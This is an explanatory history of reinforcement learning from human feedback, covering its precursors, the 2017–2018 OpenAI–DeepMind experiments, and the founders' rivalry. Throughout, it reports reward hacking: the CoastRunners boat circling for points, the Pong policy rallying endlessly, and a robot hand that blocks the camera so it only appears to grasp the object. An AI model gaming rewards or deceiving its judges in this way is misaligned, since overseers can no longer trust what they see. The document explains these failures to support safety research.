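# How reinforcement learning from human feedback began at OpenAI and DeepMind and spread through the AI industry

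## What learning from human preferences is, and the dispute about where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The computing society ACM (2025) named RLHF as the second of ChatGPT's two training phases when it gave its Turing Award to two founders of reinforcement learning. Researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, first got the method to work with deep neural networks in a joint paper in 2017. How this happened and why other companies then adopted the method are relevant to a wider argument over whether competition between AI companies helps or harms the effort to make AI do what people want.

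### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as possible. The system observes its situation, acts and receives a number, and over many attempts training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, meaning a rule that maps what it observes to what it does or writes. The reward is simple to write for chess or Go, where the system receives a point for a win and nothing for a loss. It is harder to write for most other purposes, and a mistake in the formula directly affects what the system learns to do, because the reward defines the goal.

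OpenAI ran into such a mistake in 2016 with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress through the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The policy instead found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each loop to knock over three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

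The learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020) later traced the failure to the points for hitting targets. Designers often add intermediate rewards like these to make a distant goal easier to learn, but in CoastRunners they made circling a higher-scoring strategy than racing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the reward but fails to do what people wanted. Anyone who watched the boat for ten seconds could have seen that it was not racing. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour, but they reported no trial of this.

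Rewards are also hard to write for many ordinary tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula would contain for a scrambled egg. With a rough approximation, the lagoon problem could recur. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), members of the team spent two hours writing a reward by hand for a simulated robot's backflip, and the resulting flip was much less elegant than one learned from human judgements.

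People could instead demonstrate the task, and the system could imitate them or infer a reward from their example. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person could also watch the policy and give the reward directly, but RL on hard tasks needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would be too expensive.

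### How a reward model stands in for the human judge

RLHF uses a second neural network, the reward model, so that people need to judge only a small sample of the behaviour. The reward model learns from those judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, and its score then serves as the reward.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, at first at random, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to raise the score that the reward model gives.
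2. The system picks pairs of video clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or says that they are impossible to compare.
3. A training procedure refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated scores go back to the policy.

The team asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Comparisons were also quick, with contractors taking three to five seconds on the average pair. OpenAI reported that about 900 judgements, less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach the backflip.

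People have to keep giving judgements while the policy trains, because the reward model only approximates what they want and has the least data about behaviour that nobody has yet compared. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that when feedback stopped early in the game Pong, the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. So reward hacking can still occur under a method meant to avoid it, with the policy exploiting the reward model's errors instead of a game's badly placed targets.

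The same arrangement works for text, with the language model as the policy and people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm uses the scores to improve the language model.

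### Turning choices into scores

People supply choices, and RL needs numbers. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

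where $e$ is the constant 2.718. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, and 20.1 divided by 27.5 gives 0.73, a 73% chance that the person chooses A. Only the gap counts. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. For a video clip, the score in the formula is the sum of the reward model's scores for every moment of the clip.

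Training the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, which raises the scores of the things people keep choosing. A tie counts as half a choice for each side, and the procedure leaves out pairs that the person could not compare.

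The 2017 team made one change to allow for mistakes, assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap. Without this change, a single careless click on an obvious pair would carry a very large penalty and could distort the scores.

### Three explanations of where the method came from

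OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to encourage its researchers to publish (OpenAI 2015). It had a full-time staff of 60, according to an "About" page from around 2017. DeepMind was older and better known. It was founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014, and its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, according to *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile of its chief executive. Both companies wanted to build general-purpose learning systems, which made them natural competitors, but they published the RLHF paper together in 2017.

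The rivalry explanation is that competition led developers to invent, improve or adopt the method. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues more generally that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. His evidence concerns automated auditing, in which one AI model probes another for deception and other faults. He does not discuss RLHF, so applying his argument to this history requires separate evidence. If rivalry was the cause, the record should show developers making decisions soon after a competitor's release, naming competitors as the reason in emails or testimony, and withholding technical details that gave them an advantage. Signs that the researchers had settled on the work for other reasons, before any competitor mattered,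 would count against this explanation.

The cooperation explanation credits RLHF to joint work between organisations. Its background is a worry that competition discourages such work. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark argued that companies afraid of losing a market may spend too little on safety, and they listed shared research among the remedies. They reasoned from incentives, using hypothetical companies as illustrations, and they defined cooperation broadly, as each developer taking proper precautions in the confidence that its competitors will too. The claim about RLHF is narrower and easier to check. If it is right, there should be evidence that people at each organisation contributed things the other lacked, and participants should recall that the joint project went faster or further than separate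 ones would have. The 2017 paper had authors from both laboratories and thanked both for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". That meets the easiest part of the test, but joint authorship does not show that the work needed both laboratories.

On the publication explanation, what mattered was that the results were public, whether or not anyone worked together. If that is right, we should find inventors who built on earlier published work, and adopters who had no tie to OpenAI or DeepMind and could follow the recipe from the papers alone. The explanation would look weaker if most adopters depended on unpublished know-how from newly hired staff. One complication is that developers had generally not released their reward models, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) pointed out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. A company could read how to build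 one and still have to collect its own comparisons.

These explanations can all be partly true, and some documents fit more than one of them. A joint paper that anyone can read is evidence for both cooperation and publication as causes. Leike and colleagues combined the two when they announced the paper, writing that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that good practices spread widely. An open paper is also consistent with rivalry, because researchers compete for credit by publishing. To tell the causes apart, one has to ask whether, without each of them, the method would have arrived later, in a worse form, or at much the same time.

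### Four stages that may have different causes

The answer may also depend on which part of the history is in question. The idea of preference-based reward learning, or inferring a reward from comparisons between behaviours instead of writing it by hand, is older than the collaboration. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. OpenAI did not exist until the end of 2015, so neither its rivalry nor its cooperation with DeepMind can explain where the idea came from.

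Making the idea work at scale was a separate achievement, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented it as the main contribution. Earlier systems had learned simple tasks, often using features that researchers picked by hand. The joint OpenAI and DeepMind team used deep neural networks on video games and simulated robots, and other researchers later had to scale the method again for language models. The 2017 paper's shared authorship bears most directly on who gets credit for scaling the method.

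Companies turned the method into products later still, most visibly with ChatGPT in 2022. A company competing for customers faces pressures that hardly affect a non-profit laboratory publishing experiments on Atari games, so rivalry could have been a strong cause of this step even if it played no part in the research.

The last stage is the spread of the method to other developers. Rivalry might have made companies hurry to copy a successful competitor, while a paper that two laboratories wrote together made the copying possible. Comparing dates helps to separate these causes, but only if the dates refer to the same kind of event. Adoption here means a developer's documented use of human preference comparisons to train a model, which some developers did in research well before they released a product trained that way. A company that was running such experiments before ChatGPT appeared cannot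 have started them in response to it, even if ChatGPT later prompted the company to use the method in a product.

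## The joint experiments of 2017 and 2018 and the work they built on

Researchers had trained AI systems on human judgements for years before OpenAI and DeepMind began working on the problem together. Most worked in university groups on small test problems, and each group asked people for a slightly different kind of feedback.

### Demonstrations, key presses and rankings

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward from a person's demonstrations of a task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, and in 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng published a version that later researchers compared their own methods against. The 2004 algorithm guesses a reward, trains a policy on the guess, and adjusts the guess until the expert's behaviour scores higher than every policy trained so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features that researchers choose in advance,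 such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a person watches the policy act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. A model learns to predict the key presses, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. The model resembles a reward model, but TAMER never plans ahead. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers long-term consequences before pressing a key, so the policy only needs to choose the action the trainer would rate highest now.

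Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other learning algorithms Knox and Stone listed cleared five or fewer. The best of those algorithms cleared more than 500,000 lines after thousands of games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think it could improve. Another 19 people trained it on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the algorithm spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

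Other researchers objected to numerical feedback itself. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues pointed out that in many real problems the numbers are unavailable, or designers set them arbitrarily because the algorithms need them. In a medical problem, for example, somebody has to put a number on a patient's death. They proposed ranking the possible actions in each situation instead. An earlier algorithm from the same group got its rankings by playing out each action to the end and comparing the outcomes, without consulting a person.

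The closest precursor to the 2017 method came from a French group working on robot swarms. A swarm's goal describes what all the robots do together, so nobody could write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. A person could still say which of two behaviours looked better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used such comparisons to train a robot. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the person ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm then updates its estimate of what the person likes, and the robot uses that estimate to decide what to try next.

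The group next tried to ask fewer questions. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) chose each new demonstration by estimating how good the better of the two behaviours being compared was likely to be once the person had answered. They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets the drug dose over 12 months and has to balance tumour size against toxicity. After about 15 rankings, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had received an expert demonstration at the start. The rankings came from a program rather than a doctor, and it preferred whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity.

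Real people are less reliable than that program. For a later version, described in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues assumed that a person may pick the worse of two behaviours when they are close in quality but never when the gap is large. They tested this version on simulated benchmarks and on a physical Nao robot.

Both APRIL and its predecessor required the person to watch whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), cut the runs into short excerpts, usually ten steps long. The expert saw two excerpts that began in the same situation and marked the one closer to the right behaviour. The algorithm kept a set of guesses about the policy the expert had in mind. It drew two guesses at a time and asked about a case where the two would act differently, a rule the researchers called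 query by disagreement. They also tried a slower rule, which picked the question likely to change the guesses most. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. The system also learned to swing up a two-link robot, balance a pole on a cart and keep a bicycle upright. But here too the expert was a program, which compared each excerpt with a policy the researchers had designed by hand.

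### What the 2017 team kept and changed

Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to Akrour's group and wrote that their way of asking for feedback, by showing pairs of short excerpts, "closely follows" Wilson's. They also noted that their rule for choosing questions was similar to one that Christian Daniel and colleagues had published in 2014.

The 2017 team's largest change was to represent the reward with a deep neural network, which on Atari received only the images on the screen. Akrour and Wilson had used weighted sums of features, which kept the problem small enough to solve with a few dozen answers. The 2017 team's simulated robots also had dozens of degrees of freedom, while Akrour's continuous tasks had four by the team's count. A network like this needs far more data, and short clips made that data practical to collect. The team estimated that it collected about 100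 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. Akrour and colleagues had listed learning from fragments of a run among their plans in 2012.

Wilson's excerpts started from the same situation, which requires a simulator that researchers can reset at will. Christiano's team dropped this requirement, so one clip might show a policy in a strong position and the other a policy about to lose. They told the human judges to consider only what happened in the clip, not how the policy had got there.

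The joint experiments also used human judges, unlike the Wilson paper and the 2012 Akrour paper. TAMER used human trainers too, but they had to watch the policy as it learned, which is practical for ten games of Tetris but not for an Atari policy that plays for thousands of hours.

### The training procedure in detail

Training the policy, collecting human comparisons and training the reward model happen asynchronously, so the policy keeps training using the latest reward model while people are still comparing clips.

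The team first had to hide the real goal from the policy. Atari games display a score, so the team covered it with a black rectangle, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also removed the signals for losing a life and for the end of a game, because what ends a game can reveal a good deal about its goal. They used the games' own scores, the "true reward", to grade the policy but not to train it.

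In the Atari experiments, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell steadily, to half its initial level after five million steps of play and a third after ten million. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable reward to start with, and the later ones covered situations that only a better player reaches. The reward model trained on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that old clips of bad play did not outweigh the new ones.

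Summed over all the comparisons, the penalty that training reduces is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \text{ preferred}) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \text{ preferred})\right]$$

Here $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, calculated from each clip's total score. The numbers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ represent the person's answer, and are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, or one half each for a tie. This loss is called the cross-entropy. Suppose each clip has 25 steps, and the reward model gives one clip an average of 0.12 per step and the other 0.08. The totals are 3 and 2, as in the earlier example, where the loss was 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. If the person calls the clips equal, the loss is the average of those two losses, 0.81. Equal totals would have given a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible for a tie, so ties pull the two clips' scores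 together.

The allowance for random answers replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, so the loss on any single answer can't exceed 3.0. *Programming by Feedback* assumes that people never misjudge an obvious pair. Christiano's team instead assumed a constant rate of mistakes however clear the choice, which seems closer to how someone judges several thousand clips.

The team trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. They put the models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the policy's reward. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the predicted chances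 that a person would prefer the first clip were 90%, 50% and 10%, the pair would be chosen ahead of one for which all three were 80%.

An ordinary RL algorithm then trained the policy to maximize the reward. The team chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because they expected these to cope better with a reward that keeps changing during training.

### Results on robots and Atari games

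The main experiments used tasks where a true reward existed, so the team could compare three ways of training. One policy learned from human comparisons. Another learned from "synthetic" comparisons made by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. A third learned directly from the true reward, as in ordinary RL.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and running, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary RL. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The team guessed that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

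On the Ant task, which involves a four-legged robot, feedback from human judges worked clearly better than feedback from the program. The judges were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The hand-written reward had a similar bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less effective.

The Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. With synthetic comparisons, the policy matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, caught up slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human comparisons usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones.

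There were exceptions in both directions. In Enduro, the policy trained on human judgements beat ordinary RL with the same algorithm. The player has to overtake other cars, which ordinary RL rarely managed by random experiment, so it had little to learn from. People, however, rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human judgements never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout, though the paper reports a score of about 20 on Breakout, which is poor but shows some learning.

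Every curve for human feedback, on robots and Atari alike, comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic feedback and ordinary RL average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. RL results can vary a lot between runs, so the advantage of human feedback on Ant or its failure on Qbert might not have recurred. Because time was short, an author rather than a contractor judged the clips for two of the robot tasks. The broad result does not depend on these runs, since the repeated synthetic experiments show that a few thousand comparisons carry enough information, but it is less certain that people supply that information reliably.

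The contractors were also applying a goal that someone else had set. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to judge first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. For Atari, they played each game for five minutes before judging and were given a list of what counted as good and bad. This made the results measurable, but the benchmark tasks therefore tested only whether comparisons can convey a known goal, not whether they can reveal what people want when nobody has written it down.

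The simulated robot Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using about 900 human comparisons and no predefined reward. According to OpenAI, the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person was judging. The team also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, with about 1,300. The researchers judged all of these clips themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

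Published figures differ on how much of the behaviour people had to see. The paper's abstract gives less than 1% of the policy's interactions, both in the conference version and in the revision of February 2023, while DeepMind's announcement gave around 0.1%. The settings in the paper support the abstract's figure, at least for Atari, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a full run, or 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage out of 70 hours, or about 1%.

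Human time was no longer the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons, which took five hours, would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Cutting the number of comparisons much further would have saved little.

### When the reward model or the judge was wrong

The team also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, using 700 synthetic comparisons per run on the robots and 5,500 on Atari.

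One of the most telling failures occurred when the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes led to the endless rally described earlier. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so careless judging cannot explain the failure. Its answers were correct, but they covered only situations the agent reached early in training.

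Choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and the team called its version of the method a crude approximation. On the robot tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the team used roughly the shortest clips that people could follow without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

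They also tested whether comparisons worked better than scores by training the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

A different failure appears only in OpenAI's announcement. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth.

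More feedback would have fixed the Pong policy, because anyone who saw a clip of the endless rally could mark it down, but it would not have helped with the robot hand. The people judging the hand were fooled, so the reward model accurately learned their mistaken judgements, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the deceptive behaviour. RLHF is limited by what its judges can see, and the first experiments had already reached this limit on a task as simple as picking something up.

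### Adding demonstrations in 2018

The collaboration's second paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dealt with games in which an untrained agent almost never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a policy that moves at random scores nothing, and a person comparing two clips of it has little reason to prefer either. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues were also concerned that comparisons provide little information, by their estimate a few hundred bits per person per hour.

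Their solution was to start with human demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each title. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings and was then trained with a reward model based on comparisons, much as in 2017. Developers later trained language models in the same order, with imitation first and preferences second.

The team tested nine games. Six were from the earlier paper, and they added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. They compared policies trained only by imitation, only from comparisons, and with both. A further variant also generated comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the novice policy. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at their estimated rate, and shorter runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Most of the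 answers were again synthetic.

Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, according to the abstract. Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, the policy did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert was a weak player and imitation held the policy back.

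The team also reported the expert's scores and those of the same algorithm trained with the true reward. The figures in the middle column come from training with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic comparisons and the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Expert's average score | Policy with learned reward | Policy with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
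| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues counted the results on Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The learned reward fell short of the true one in seven games, but the comparisons covered under 1% of the play, while the true reward was available at every step. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and collects divers but has to surface for air, and the policy never learned to surface. One reason is that a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Clips worth 11 points and 100 points would both beat a clip worth 10, and the recorded answer would be the same. The reward model therefore could not easily learn that bringing divers to the surface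 was worth far more than shooting another fish.

In one set of runs, people judged the clips, and the results were less encouraging than in 2017. Human feedback worked better than the program's feedback only in Beamrider, and it was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Human mistakes were part of the reason. The researchers measured errors in 5% to 10% of human answers, whereas assuming that 10% of answers are random implies an error rate of only about 5%, since a random answer is right half the time.

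The other problems came from people trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips where the policy hit the ball over clips where it scored, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for dying, and the policy became passive. The 2017 paper had credited the same habit of rewarding apparent progress for the good results on Ant and Enduro. Whether the habit helps or harms seems to depend on whether people guess correctly which steps lead to success.

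To study reward hacking, Ibarz's team then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued.

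While the reward model was still learning, such episodes were temporary. The exploit soon appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the next version of the reward model stopped rewarding it. The researchers concluded that feedback during training was effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. This is good evidence that such feedback corrects a reward model's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it corrects the judge's, because in most of these runs the judge was a program with access to the true score, which could not have been fooled in the way the robot hand fooled people.

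Ibarz's team also dropped the first paper's ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement did no better than choosing at random and slowed training down. They used a different kind of RL algorithm, DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action. The approach worked with both algorithms, but the scores depended on which one was used. In synthetic tests without demonstrations, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 policy had scored nothing, but only 3,000 on BeamRider, where the 2017 policy had scored 10,000.

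### What was new, and whether it took two laboratories

Together, the papers are strong evidence that the method was feasible. The researchers knew the true reward on most tasks, so they could measure how much of it the comparisons had conveyed, and they got useful results with two different families of RL algorithm. The new element was scale, as Christiano and colleagues had stressed. A 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, likewise presented both joint papers as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep RL.

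That is a narrower achievement than inventing the method. By 2014, published papers already contained the pairwise comparisons, the learned score, the selection of informative questions and a model of human error. Public money had paid for much of this work. Akrour's group thanked European and French research programmes, Wilson's the US Office of Naval Research, and Knox and Stone the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. The 2017 team had read these papers and stated what they took from each, which directly supports the publication explanation for the origin of the idea.

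OpenAI and DeepMind both contributed researchers to the experiments. The 2017 paper has three authors from each side, counting Tom Brown, who did the work at OpenAI but had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version. Four DeepMind researchers and two from OpenAI wrote the 2018 paper. The experiments don't show whether scaling up the idea required the two companies to work together, because nobody ran the same project inside one laboratory for comparison.

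Researchers at either laboratory could have used much of the other's technical work without speaking to its staff. In 2016, DeepMind researchers published the RL algorithm that the 2017 team used on Atari, and OpenAI released Gym, the software through which the team ran the games and robots. A joint project could still have added expertise, effort and good judgement about what to try. But neither paper records who designed its algorithm, wrote the code or ran which experiments, so that evidence has to come from the participants.

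## What participants and records say about why OpenAI and DeepMind cooperated

OpenAI's founders regarded DeepMind as the competitor they most needed to beat, even after researchers from the two laboratories began writing papers together. The founders' private views are known from their emails, many of which became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, later sued OpenAI. The researchers who did the joint work discussed it in announcements, interviews and one later recollection. When they mentioned competition, it was mostly as something to prevent.

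### A laboratory founded to compete with Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement".

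OpenAI and DeepMind first competed over hiring. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. He wrote that DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, the founding team had accepted offers of $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave them $100,000 more and asked them to promise to ignore any counteroffers. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to offer more and wrote that they would get the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

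This hostility outlasted the first joint paper, so the cooperation did not come from goodwill towards DeepMind among OpenAI's founders. In September 2017, three months after the paper appeared, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month.

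These emails are very strong evidence of why OpenAI was founded, because the people making the decisions wrote them privately at the time, but they are much weaker evidence about RLHF. On 12 June 2017, the day DeepMind announced the joint paper, Sutskever sent Musk the first of his regular updates. Its headings covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, rapid learning of new games, robotics, and self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. None was about human feedback or safety. If the founders had seen human feedback as a way to get ahead of DeepMind, they would probably have given it a heading and had little reason to let their staff develop it with DeepMind.

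Still, the collection is a poor source on the safety team's reasons. The emails became public because of a dispute about OpenAI's structure and control, and OpenAI published some of them in its own defence. Nearly all are between Musk, his staff and the other founders. The safety team is mentioned briefly in January 2018, when Altman told Musk that some of its members were worried about a plan to raise money. The founders also had a reason to dwell on the competition, because Musk was a donor and said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

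The emails suggest that rivalry made OpenAI more open at first. In November 2015 Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", although it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. A joint safety paper fitted this strategy well because it gave away little that the founders cared about and made OpenAI more attractive to the researchers it wanted to hire. Cooperation and publication could therefore have been ways of competing, although no released email connects the paper to this strategy.

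OpenAI's published research also helped DeepMind, its competitor. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms for its "parkour" results. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, warned Musk that others could copy a published advance almost immediately. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete, its open research might be helping Google "for free".

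Musk's case reached a jury in 2026. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk sought $150 billion and accused the company of abandoning its founding mission for commercial interests. OpenAI replied that he had supported commercial structures while he was involved. The trial covered internal communications, the company's restructuring and its business partnerships. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict therefore did not decide whose account of the founding was right.

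### An earlier paper, written without DeepMind

The safety researchers had their own history of working across institutions. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five practical ways in which an AI system might cause harm by accident. They illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
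- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw out a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, and it can't ask a person about every object (scalable oversight).
- While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

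Dario Amodei, one of the two lead authors, discussed the paper a year later in a careers podcast interview, Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). He had found existing writing on AI safety too abstract to act on, and he thought most machine learning researchers believed the subject was about AI systems maliciously attacking their creators. He wanted problems that people could test on current systems and that would still matter for much more powerful ones. RLHF was an attempt to address two of the paper's five problems, reward hacking and scalable oversight.

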